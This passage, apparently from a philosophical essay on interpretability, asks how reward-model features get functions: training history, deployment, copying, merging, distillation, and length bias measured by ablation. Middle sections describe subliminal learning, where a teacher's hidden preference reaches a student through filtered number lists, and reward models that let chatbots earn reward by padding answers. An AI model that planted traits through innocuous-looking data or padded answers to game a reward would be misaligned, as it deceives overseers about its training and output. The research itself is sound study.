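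A defender of the deployment account could reply that the feature may represent gender because this helps with another task, such as choosing pronouns for a summary of the application. If it has no such use, the defender could say that the feature carries information about gender and that the score depends on it. This is enough to explain and repair the unfair ranking, but it doesn't use a deployment function. If the training data came from managers who favoured men, the training-history account gives a better explanation. The feature helped to predict the managers' decisions, so it has the function of tracking gender and performs it correctly, and the fault lies in what the managers rewarded. The deployment account can only describe the ranking as a failure of the system and gives the feature no function that explains it.

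The last case is a model that nobody has deployed yet. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a reward model in March and releases it in June. If the laboratory designed the model to choose helpful answers, it already has that function in March under the definition, because designing a system for a purpose is enough. But some developers build models without a particular use in mind and let customers decide. If such a model were finished and released on the same dates, its features would have no specific deployment functions until June, when they would acquire them without any change to the weights. On the training-history account, their functions would already be settled in March.

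In the meantime, a defender can describe functions as conditional. If a help desk used the model, a certain feature would be for tracking complete explanations, and if a phone company used it to flag long replies, the same feature would be for tracking length. An auditor who has to decide in May whether the laboratory should release the model can calculate C for each proposed use. If the feature helps the model flag long replies but makes it worse at choosing helpful answers, the auditor can recommend releasing the model for flagging replies and retraining it for choosing answers.

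## Handling features whose history is layered, copied or missing

On the training-history account, the undeployed reward model's features already have their functions when training ends in March. But training usually has several stages with different aims, and developers also copy, merge and edit networks afterwards. To base a feature's function on its history, we have to decide which history counts.

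### When later training gives a feature a new use

Suppose a language model has a feature that rises with the length of a passage, which helps it predict when the passage will end. Developers then turn the model into a reward model by training it on preference pairs from raters who preferred thorough answers. This training strengthens the connection between the feature and the score. On Millikan's account, the feature helped predict the raters' choices by indicating thoroughness rather than length. Its rise on a padded answer is therefore correct if its function comes from the original use and mistaken if it comes from the new one.

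Biology has the same problem. Penguins swim with flippers that evolved from wings their ancestors used for flying. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function is whatever effect explains why selection maintained it in the recent past. By this rule, the flippers are for swimming, and a kiwi's tiny wings are no longer for flying. On a rival view, a trait's function is whatever effect made it spread originally.

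Both parts of the history are useful to an engineer, because the original use explains why the feature responds to the texts it does and the new use explains why it affects the score. If preference training changed only the feature's connection to the score, we could say that the earlier weights are for computing length and the connection is for favouring thorough answers. If it also changed how the network computes the feature, the two functions are harder to separate. Comparing the feature's activations on the same texts before and after preference training would show which happened.

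Godfrey-Smith's rule also needs a definition of "recent". Suppose the developers finish with a day of safety training in which the two answers in each pair always have the same length. If only the last stage counts, the length feature loses its function, although it affects the score as much as before. It seems better to count the last stage in which the updates depended on the feature, however long ago that was.

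### Whether training maintained an untouched feature

In animals, the survival of a complex organ is evidence that it is still useful. Mutations keep damaging organs, and many organs use energy, so an organ tends to deteriorate unless selection keeps removing the animals in which it works badly. Cave fish that no longer need eyes, for example, tend to lose them over generations. Gradient descent doesn't damage unused parts in this way. If a feature doesn't affect the loss, and small changes to it wouldn't either, its gradient is zero and its weights don't change.

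To test whether training is maintaining a feature, we can disturb the feature and see whether the training data push it back. In the accuracy-and-length example, suppose the accuracy weight is 4 and the length weight is near its settled value of 1.1. The table gives the push on the length weight after we lower it to 0.6 or raise it to 1.6.

| Later training data | Push at 0.6 | Push at 1.6 | What training is doing |
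| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More of the original pairs | +0.0057 | −0.0050 | maintaining the weight |
| Pairs of answers with equal length | 0 | 0 | leaving it alone |
| Ties between answers of unequal length | −0.15 | −0.33 | removing it |

The length weight would stay at 1.1 in the first two rows if we didn't disturb it, so we can't tell from its survival which of the two cases we have. Only the first case is maintenance in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

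Weight decay shrinks weights that gradient updates don't maintain, at a rate that depends on the settings. In a common version, each step removes a fraction of the weight equal to the learning rate times a decay constant. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a constant of 0.1, a weight without such updates halves in about 23,000 steps, so a long pre-training run would remove most of it. Fine-tuning often uses a much lower learning rate. At 0.00001, halving would take about 693,000 steps, and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would shrink the weight by only 0.1%.

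Many developers fine-tune in a way that can't remove old weights at all. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The correction can cancel an old feature's influence, but W₀ itself survives whatever it does.

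Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* describes a rat with one connection that makes it eat red things and another that makes it eat blue things. Only the red things are food, so the rat's brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. The first connection gets the function of causing feeding because this effect explains why it lasted and the second didn't. By contrast, when developers freeze W₀, useful and useless connections last equally well, so surviving fine-tuning gives neither a function. On the original-use view, a frozen feature keeps the function it got in pre-training.

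### Features that arose without helping

Some features, or some of their effects, never helped at any stage of training. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the same point about biology in 1979, using the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice as their example. Spandrels are the tapering spaces where a dome rests on arches. Those in St Mark's hold mosaics, but the architect didn't add them for that purpose, because any such building has them.

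By-products arise in networks partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Suppose the directions for length and Spanish text in a reward model have a cosine of 0.1. If training adds three units of the length direction to the weights w that produce the score, Spanish answers also gain 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points for each unit of the Spanish feature. This bonus has no effect on the loss if the training pairs contain no Spanish. If Spanish answers were common and the bonus caused errors, training would reduce it.

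On the training-history account, the Spanish feature therefore doesn't have the function of raising the score. It could acquire this function later, just as an architect might keep spandrels for their mosaics. If the developers train on pairs in which Spanish-speaking customers preferred Spanish answers, those pairs will maintain the bonus. On Godfrey-Smith's rule, the feature would then have that function, although the reason it first appeared would be the same.

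A network can also have features before training begins. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. One random version was the network before its first training step. For two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained word vectors in only one of them. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word or word fragment occurred.

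A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. With the larger models, its scores were similar for trained and random networks and near chance for the control. With the smallest models, its scores were lower for random networks than for trained ones.

An autoencoder can find features in a random network because the network receives the same vector each time a word occurs and transforms it by fixed rules. If the input is a sum of directions, x = Σ zᵢdᵢ, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ). Each direction dᵢ becomes a new fixed direction Wdᵢ that is active on the same texts. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also make this structure sparser, but they leave open whether that matters more than preserving the structure already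 in the input.

A good match between a label and the texts that activate a feature is therefore not evidence that training gave the feature a function. A feature labelled "apologies" might respond to "sorry" even in an untrained network. The label would describe the feature accurately, but detecting apologies wouldn't be its function on any account that requires a history of success.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In every layer of the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words or word fragments, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of them. They stress that their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained networks.

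Researchers can guard against this mistake by running the same search on the network's initial weights. A feature found there arose by chance, though its later connection to the score may still have a history of helping.

### Exact copies and merged models

A downloaded copy of a reward model has not itself been trained, but on theories that base function on copying, its features can still inherit functions from the original's. Garson and Papineau think copying requires more than causation. They deny that a new connection between brain cells is a copy of an earlier one that made its growth possible. They compare this with a woman whose first child brings her so much joy that she has another. The first child is a cause of the second, but the second isn't a copy of the first. In reproduction, such as cell division, the causal connection is much tighter, and the offspring resembles its parent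 more than it resembles the parent's rivals.

A downloaded file meets both conditions, since each weight in it comes from the corresponding weight in the original. A damaged copy can inherit a function that it can't perform, so the capitals feature that compression disabled in the phone version of the chatbot counts as malfunctioning. If two customers later fine-tune their copies on different data, the copies still share their original functions, but on Godfrey-Smith's rule the training can give the same feature a different current function in each copy.

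Merging is less straightforward. Developers sometimes average the weights of two models, hoping to combine their strengths. Suppose two reward models both compute the score 4 × accuracy + 1 × length, but with their internal units in opposite orders:

| | First unit | Its weight in the score | Second unit | Its weight in the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | accuracy | 4 | length | 1 |
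| Model B | length | 1 | accuracy | 4 |
| Average | half of each | 2.5 | half of each | 2.5 |

The merged model computes 2.5 × accuracy + 2.5 × length, so it relies on length as much as on accuracy, although neither parent did. Each merged unit descends from an accuracy unit and a length unit, but no training rewarded a network for the mixture. Saying that the unit inherited only one parent's function would be arbitrary. Developers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, which makes the units more likely to correspond. If both parents had length in the same position, the merged feature could inherit its function as a plain copy does.

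### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, developers train a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. They don't copy any weights, so the student's features have their own training history. For example, if a company trains a small reward model to match a large one's scores, training strengthens a length feature in the small model because the feature helps match those scores, including the mistaken ones.

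A surprising result makes it harder to say what passes from teacher to student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
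2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train the student, usually the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues trained models on 10,000 number lists, then asked 50 questions 100 times each. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The test after training used the same system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) as the training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%.

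An invented model with two adjustable weights, u and v, shows how a student model could acquire a preference by training on numbers its teacher writes. Both weights start at zero. Raising u makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Its tendency to write 7 is 0.2u + v, and its tendency to write 4 is 0.2u − v. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its u to 1, so both tendencies become 0.2. A student with the same starting weights can match both tendencies only by reaching u = 1 and v = 0. It then favours owls as much as the teacher does, although there were no owls in its training data. In a student with different starting weights, the weight that raises both tendencies might have nothing to do with owls.

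On the training-history account, u's function in this student is to fit the teacher's numbers, because each increase in u reduced the error on the numbers and its effect on owls did not affect the loss. The owl preference is a by-product, like the bonus for Spanish answers. The blog post *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes that this happens in real models because features for numbers overlap by chance with features for liking animals. In its two small test models, suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning.

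But if distillation counts as copying, the student might inherit the teacher's function too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for something like copying. They measured the average shift that the instruction to love an animal caused in the teacher's activations, and called it the teacher's vector. Training the student on the teacher's numbers shifted its activations in a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

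They also added random vectors to teachers, and the students learned these too, without any recognisable change in behaviour. So the process can reproduce a direction in the student whether or not the direction does anything meaningful. This meets Garson and Papineau's conditions fairly well, since the student's direction resembles the teacher's and depends closely on it.

The case for copying is weaker when the two models are different. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used language models of 160 million parameters and varied what teacher and student shared. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

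| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require the models to share starting weights. Blank and colleagues had argued that the effect doesn't transfer between models because each model represents concepts differently. Tang and colleagues show that some transfer remains, but this difference in representation makes it doubtful that the student's direction is a copy of the teacher's. They also found the effect when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, which is evidence against the claim that the effect is only an artefact of LoRA.

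The signal can be quite crude. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently, matching only how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. These artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three versions of the 160-million-parameter model, but only 5% to 36% in another family of models.

In a different kind of distillation, there is a stronger case that the preference itself has a function. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text without animals and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, including "bear", even though that word never appeared. Favouring bears could therefore reduce the loss directly by bringing the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, leaving 43 animal names out of the loss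 greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The remaining effect may be a by-product, although Tang and colleagues caution that some related words may have stayed in the loss.

An auditor therefore can't infer from the topic of the training text which features the training strengthened. To assign a function to the student's new preference, the auditor has to check whether the loss compared the relevant words.

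### Networks and signals without a training history

In 1987, Donald Davidson described the extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living man. This Swampman behaves as the man would, but he has no history of evolution or learning. On a strictly historical theory, his heart isn't for pumping and his thoughts aren't about anything.

The equivalent for networks is a file of random bits that happens to match a trained reward model. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so the chance of a match is one in 2 to the power of 112 billion. An auditor who receives a file without training records can therefore safely assume that it has a history, and the difficulty is finding out what that history was.

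Demski's essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* separates two senses in which something can be optimised. A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution or training, shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming it serves a purpose, whatever its origin. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense, and so is a cloud of gas whose particles briefly spell "1+1=2", which must happen somewhere if there is enough gas. Demski concludes that we can choose either notion, depending on whether we mind saying that the gas means something.

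The gas is a warning for interpretability because someone who searches through a million autoencoder features may find one that looks as if it detects deception, just as someone who searches through enough gas will find a message. One commenter on the essay replies that the gas has no mechanism that produces the message for something else to use, whereas Swampman has all the mechanisms of an ordinary person. By this standard, the features in a chance duplicate of the reward model would have content, because its final layer uses them to compute a score. But the standard wouldn't tell us whether the feature in the opening case is about thoroughness or length, because the network's structure fits both.

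*The Concept of Representation in ML* reports Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he learns from feedback. The duplicate reward model could acquire content the same way if someone trained it on the original pairs. If its length weight were already at the settled value of 1.1, the pushes from the two kinds of pair would cancel and the weight would hardly move, but it would still get a function. A duplicate put straight into use with its weights frozen would never receive the feedback that Shea requires.

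David Papineau, whom Demski cites, instead replies that teleosemantics is a scientific theory, like the claim that water is H₂O. Such a theory has to fit the actual world, so an imaginary case can't refute it. This reply works for Swampman and the chance duplicate, but it doesn't cover signals that developers actually add to networks without training.

A steering vector is one such signal. Suppose developers want a chatbot to answer customers thoroughly. They compute its average activations when it is told to be thorough, subtract its average activations under a neutral instruction, and add the difference whenever a customer asks a question. The resulting vector has the same kind of function as the metal strip in a thermostat, because its designers intended it to have a particular effect. But a steering vector can fail to have the intended effect. Blank and colleagues computed vectors for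 16 animals, and for four of them, including frogs and giraffes, one of their models never named the animal when the vector was added. Such a vector still has a function if its designer's intention is enough, but not under Williams's definition of deployment functions, which requires the component to help.

If an engineer sets the weight of a length feature to −1 by hand so that longer answers score lower, the connection's function is to penalise length, because that is why the engineer set it. The feature itself keeps whatever function it got from training. If the developers then resume training and the data keep the weight near −1, training becomes a second source of the connection's function.

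The table shows what each account implies for these cases. It leaves out role functions, which exist wherever a signal contributes to the capacity under study.

| Case | Original use | Recent maintenance | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length feature from pre-training that preference training put to use | tracking length to predict text | helping to predict raters' choices | whatever it does that helps in the current use |
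| Feature in frozen weights that fine-tuning never used | function from pre-training | none from fine-tuning | only if it helps now |
| Bonus for Spanish answers | none | none unless later training maintains it | only if it helps now |
| Feature in a network with random weights | none | none | none, since the network does nothing useful |
| Exact copy | same as the original | same, until further training changes it | depends on who uses the copy |
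| Unit merged from accuracy and length | no single function | none until further training | only if it helps now |
| Owl preference learned from numbers | by-product, unless inherited from the teacher | by-product | none, if nobody wanted it |
| Chance duplicate of a reward model | none | none until feedback stabilises it | has one once somebody uses it |
| Steering vector or hand-edited weight | none from training | none until training maintains it | what developers added it for, if it works |

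## Weighing the view that neither training nor deployment fixes a function

The chance duplicate of a reward model gives every answer the same score as the original does, but on a strictly historical theory only the original's features have functions. An engineer who wanted to stop either model from favouring padded answers would run the same experiments and change the same weights. We might conclude that assigning functions to features, whether based on the network's training or its use, adds nothing to our knowledge of the network.

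### Causal roles without purposes

The simplest defence of this conclusion is that role functions are enough. A length feature that raises the score helps the model choose between ordinary answers, but it also makes the model favour padded ones. The feature has a role in both effects, and someone may want to explain either. On this view, no further fact makes one of these roles the feature's purpose.

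*Representation with a Capital 'r'* shows how much research can do without appealing to training or deployment. The paper recommends that researchers specify how later stages read a signal and then test this by disturbing the signal. It calls the result "functional use", but the test requires only the system as it is now.

Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that explanations in terms of representation can also work without any special property behind them. Suppose you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked. You would probably treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, then check whether the circuits behaved like logic gates. You would be using a familiar structure to model an unfamiliar one, which works whether or not the pulses really stand for numbers.

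The choice of model can even be arbitrary. Suppose a circuit outputs a high voltage when both of its inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If a high voltage counts as 1, the circuit computes AND. It computes OR if a low voltage counts as 1, because it then outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. Both descriptions correctly predict every voltage. "Thoroughness" and "length", however, predict different activations on a padded answer. A defender of the role-only view can therefore test the feature on padded answers and keep whichever description predicts better, without claiming that the feature ought to have done anything else.

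Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, holds a similar view of the brain. She accepts that internal states are real and have effects, but regards their content as a "gloss" that theorists add to make an explanation easier to follow. Theorists can't add just any content, since states could represent share prices only if they were causally connected to the market and tracked it. But Egan argues that we can explain a system's successes and occasional failures by what it computes and how its states normally vary with its surroundings. On this view, the explanation for the reward model is that padding makes an answer longer, length raises the feature and the feature raises the score, and saying that the model mistook padding for thoroughness adds no further cause.

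Some philosophers think content does more than this. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content's role in explanation against Egan. Bechtel (2016), in *Investigating neural representations*, uses the history of research on place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location, to argue that describing brain activity as representational helps scientists find the mechanism. Egan partly agrees, since she says that a label can stand in for a theory nobody has worked out yet. Labels can also guide research on networks. A researcher who suspects that a feature is for thoroughness will test it on short proofs and padded summaries, which a list of the texts that activate it would give no reason to pick. But a hypothesis can lead to good experiments even if there is no fact about what the feature is for.

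The role-only view suits some components particularly well. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent method of working out the state of the board. If a rule helps in some positions and causes errors in others, we can list its effects in both, and asking whether the rule is for tracking the board may tell us nothing more.

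Many researchers don't seem to have functions in mind when they talk about representation. Favela and Machery (2024) summarise a survey of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"*. Telling respondents that a brain state had a function made no difference to their willingness to call it a representation. This suggests that an auditor who reads "the model represents length" shouldn't assume that the writer meant to assign a function, though a survey about words can't show that functions are unimportant.

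### Different answers to different questions

A more moderate position keeps all three notions of function but uses each to answer a different question, so the training-history and deployment accounts don't conflict. Training history explains why a feature exists, its causal role explains what it does now, and people's purposes determine how to judge it.

Egan treats the frog this way. To explain how frogs survive in their environment, we will probably say that the brain state represents flies. To explain how the frog's visual system works, "small dark moving thing" may be a better description. Likewise, "thoroughness" may best explain why a reward model's feature helped to predict the raters' choices, while "length" best explains how the network computes the feature.

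Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, also argues for pluralism about what gives states their content, and suggests investigating this question separately for a variety of models that make successful predictions. Rosa Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes four notions of representation, including conscious thoughts and patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest. She recommends asking, in each context, what we want the notion for.

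Baker and colleagues show that the content we assign can change with the user. For the person who has it, a pattern of brain activity might concern some thought, while a login system might use it only to identify that person. An auditor could similarly use a reward model's length feature to detect when a chatbot has started to pad its answers. Citing *Putting Representations to Use* (2022) by Cao, who is one of the group, they add that scientists who describe a brain as having representations usually treat them as useful to the brain itself. They conclude that the question of which notion is really representation matters much less in neuroscience. We can still ask whether a system has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it.

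This position removes contradictions only if people say which question they are answering. Suppose a safety report states that a feature is for detecting fraud, because training rewarded the model for catching fraud. A manager may take this as a prediction that the feature will catch next month's fraud, which the training history alone doesn't support.

A single question about a feature's function can still lack a determinate answer. If the training record doesn't show whether length or thoroughness explains the feature's history, knowing how the network computes the feature or what the company wants from it won't tell us which one does.

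### Properties without a human name

"Thoroughness" and "length" may both be the wrong labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's contents could be "alien" because of its unusual training history and conditions of success, so their suggestion doesn't imply that training fails to fix functions. Training might give a feature a definite function that none of our usual labels expresses.

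For example, suppose a feature rises by one unit for every sentence whose main noun has not appeared in the previous forty words. It rises on most thorough answers and most long ones. It also rises on padding that uses synonyms, but not on padding that repeats the same words. It stays low on a proof that keeps referring to the same triangle. We can describe this property, but nobody would have proposed it as a label.

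A probe labelled as a truth detector may be detecting something else. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones. On the negations of those statements, the probes did worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do this, because it would accept "Paris is not the capital of France". Millière and Buckner say that the probes may have learned something like whether a sentence is a simple, positive one found on Wikipedia. The result is about the probes, so it doesn't show that the language model itself uses this property.

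Some evidence seems to count against alien content. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis," large models trained on different kinds of data develop similar internal structures because they all approximate the same reality. If so, we might expect their features to match familiar parts of that reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* replies that similarity between two models doesn't settle what either one represents, and that two models could share a feature that matches no human concept. It also cites Gröger and colleagues (2026), who prove that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When they corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared, though some local similarity remained.

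Claiming that a feature has alien content is too easy, however, because any feature perfectly tracks the property of activating that feature and, described this way, never makes a mistake. To be informative, a researcher has to specify the property without mentioning the feature. One way is to write a program that predicts the feature's activation on half of a set of training texts, then check it on the other half. Where the program and the feature disagree, the researcher can substitute the program's value and see whether the model's loss falls. If it does, the feature's own values were making the model worse, which is a reason to call them errors. If the loss rises, the program has missed something that made the feature useful. This test provides a standard of error even for an unfamiliar property, but the standard comes from training, so someone who thinks that training fixes no functions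 can't use it.

### Whether error needs a standard

The main objection to the role-only view is that it can't distinguish a feature that makes a mistake from one that has a different function. Millière and Buckner point out that testing what information a state carries and how the network uses it isn't enough to settle this. Without a theory of what the state is supposed to do, we can't tell a representation, which can be wrong, from a mere link in a causal chain.

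Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain area that responds to faces and, they suppose, responds the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its task is to identify other people.

A defender of the role-only view can reply that engineers supply a standard when they need one. A team that wants helpful answers can check the feature against thoroughness, a team that flags overlong replies can check it against length, and either can calculate an error rate. Harding's test for misrepresentation, which corrects a signal and checks whether the output improves, works with a standard chosen this way.

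The role-only view sounds like the deployment account, but it better handles the model that marked women down when ranking job applicants. The feature responsible had no deployment function, yet the auditor can still choose gender as the standard, even though no one deployed the model to detect it. She can then measure how accurately the feature tracks gender and how much it lowers women's scores. Another investigator could compare the same feature with a different property without disagreeing with her about what the feature is really for.

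Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a condition that this reply doesn't meet. For the kind of representation that supports reasoning, Wu requires failures to register within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. A reward model's wrong scores change its weights during training, but once developers freeze the weights, a wrong score changes nothing in the model. Engineers can still call the score wrong, but on Wu's condition this doesn't make it a misrepresentation by the model. This matters for deciding whether the model has beliefs, but much less for stopping it from giving padded answers high scores.

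Wu adds that anyone who treats content as an interpretation must still say which systems qualify for such an interpretation. Egan requires a causal connection, which excludes some systems, but a heart rate that rises with excitement also meets that requirement.

A practical weakness of the role-only view is that it lets people choose a convenient standard. A supplier whose thoroughness detector responds to padding could rename it a length detector and report that it makes no errors. On this view, the customer can't say the supplier is wrong about the feature's function, only that this isn't the standard they agreed on. So the customer needs the standard in writing before anyone runs the tests.

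We also can't tell from a standard for the model's output which part of the model is at fault. Baker and colleagues describe people wearing prism glasses, which shift the image reaching the eyes. The wearers reach to the wrong side of an object, although their visual system still carries information about where it is. The fault may lie in how later stages use that information. When a reward model favours padding, it is likewise unclear whether the feature or the score is at fault.

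### What settling the dispute would change

Suppose two engineers have the same weights, training records and test results for a reward model. Because they hold different theories of function, one says a feature is for tracking thoroughness and the other says it is for tracking length. They should still predict the same score for every answer, since the weights determine it, and the same effect of further training, which depends on the weights, the data, the loss and the training settings. If they agree on these facts, settling their dispute about function can't change a prediction about the network.

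It needn't change the repair either. Suppose the feature is thoroughness plus length, and the score equals the feature:

| Answer | Thoroughness | Length | Score before repair | Score after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padded | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Short and complete | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The engineer who thinks the feature is a faulty thoroughness detector removes length from the feature, while the one who thinks it is a length detector leaves the feature unchanged and subtracts length from the score. Both repairs produce the scores in the last column.

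The two repairs have different effects if something else uses the feature. Suppose another team flags a reply as overlong whenever the feature exceeds 3.8. If the first engineer removes length from the feature, its value on the padded answer falls from 4 to 0 and the flag stops working, but it still works after the second engineer's repair. To choose between the repairs, the engineers need to know what else uses the feature, which is a fact about its present role.

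The choice of theory could affect who pays for the repair. If a contract requires the supplier to fix malfunctions, and hurried raters taught the model to prefer length, the feature is working properly on the training-history account but may be malfunctioning on the deployment account. The parties can avoid this dispute by defining "malfunction" in the contract.

Settling a dispute about the facts behind a function, by contrast, can change the repair. On Millikan's account, the feature's function depends on whether the raters preferred thoroughness or length. Suppose the two properties always occurred together in training, so each now has a weight of 2. The engineers ask the same raters to compare a thorough answer with one that is a unit longer and a unit less thorough. The model gives both the same score. The next update lowers the length weight by half the step size if the raters choose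 the thorough answer, and raises it by the same amount if they choose the longer one. More labels from these raters would therefore repair the model in the first case and make it worse in the second. The engineers can find out which case they are in by asking the raters to judge a few such pairs before paying for thousands.

A mistake about which property the feature tracks could also spoil the repair. Suppose the feature responds to new nouns, as in the earlier example, but the engineers believe it responds to length. They train the model on padded answers that raters rejected, but the padding only repeats the same words. The feature is already low on these answers, so the training does little to reduce its influence. A chatbot trained on the repaired model's scores could still earn a high reward by padding its answers with synonyms.

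## Applying the tests to features of reward models

The engineers in these invented examples have complete training records and can see exactly what their feature computes. Researchers who study real reward models have less information. They first have to find a signal worth testing, and much of the evidence about it comes from experiments that other groups ran for other purposes. Length is a good case to try because several groups have made answers longer, or removed a length signal from a model, and measured the effect on the score.

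### Finding features that affect the score

Most tools for interpreting language models measure an internal signal by its effect on next-word probabilities. A reward model outputs a single score, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures signals by how far they move the activations along the weights w that produce the score. Its developers tested it on two reward models, using about 695 preference pairs for each.

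*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the features into the reward model itself, in a design called SARM. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They then discarded the later layers, attached the encoder to the middle layer, and trained the result on about 80,000 preference pairs. This training adjusted the earlier layers and gave each feature a weight in the score, while the encoder stayed fixed. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer.

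SARM computes its score from these features, so an auditor can read each feature's contribution directly, whereas the autoencoder in *SAFER* only approximates a reward model that works without it. Building the features into the model didn't worsen its benchmark performance. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 68.4 for a version whose encoder started from random weights.

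The language model GPT-4o labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +8.01 × 10⁻⁴, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −8.77 × 10⁻⁴. Some labels only roughly match the texts. For example, the passages printed for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases, which might help a fugitive but is not derogatory or offensive.

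The researchers took the feature most closely associated with preferred answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant, to test whether it controlled the score as its label implied. On RewardBench 2's safety questions, scores for the preferred answers rose and scores for the others hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature distinguishes the preferred answers from the others. But the preferred answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, so a feature that responded only to the wording of refusals might have passed the same test.

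The choice of sample texts can also mislead whoever labels a feature. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for features in small language models they had trained with rewards for positive sentiment, and took their sample texts from film reviews. In one tuned model, 21 of the 50 features they examined had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films. In the model before tuning, 13 of 50 did, which is implausibly many for a general language model. They point out that if every sample is a film review, a feature for negative opinions looks the same as a feature for negative opinions of films.

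### Whether the score depends on length

Fein and colleagues computed their length signal by subtracting the average of the last activation vectors for the short mathematics solutions from the average for the wordy ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction p. To remove it, they replaced each activation vector h with

h − (p · h)p,

which lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p).

On the solutions used to compute p, removing p always gives the two groups the same average score, because it eliminates the whole average difference between them. This happens whatever property of the wordy solutions had affected the score, so only tests on other texts are informative. One of the five models, an older one from the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa, gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.611 between score and length.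 Removing p reduced the correlation to 0.067, so this model's score depends on the direction even for texts far outside school mathematics.

On the mathematics problems, several of the newer models penalised wordiness, sometimes scoring a short wrong solution above a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to prevent a preference for length. Yet on RewardBench 2, one of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.267), and removing the direction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.305. One model can be biased against length on some inputs and towards it on others. The mathematics test compares solutions with correctness held fixed, while RewardBench 2 mixes many kinds of question, and the longer answers there may often be better.

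An auditor who ablates a signal also has to choose what to replace it with. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with setting them to their average, and used zero because the average gave more variable results. For a direction in the last layer, the choice can't affect any ranking, since changing the constant that replaces p · h shifts every score by the same amount. The choice matters for signals in earlier layers because later layers may respond to the replacement value in complicated ways.

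### What the training pairs rewarded

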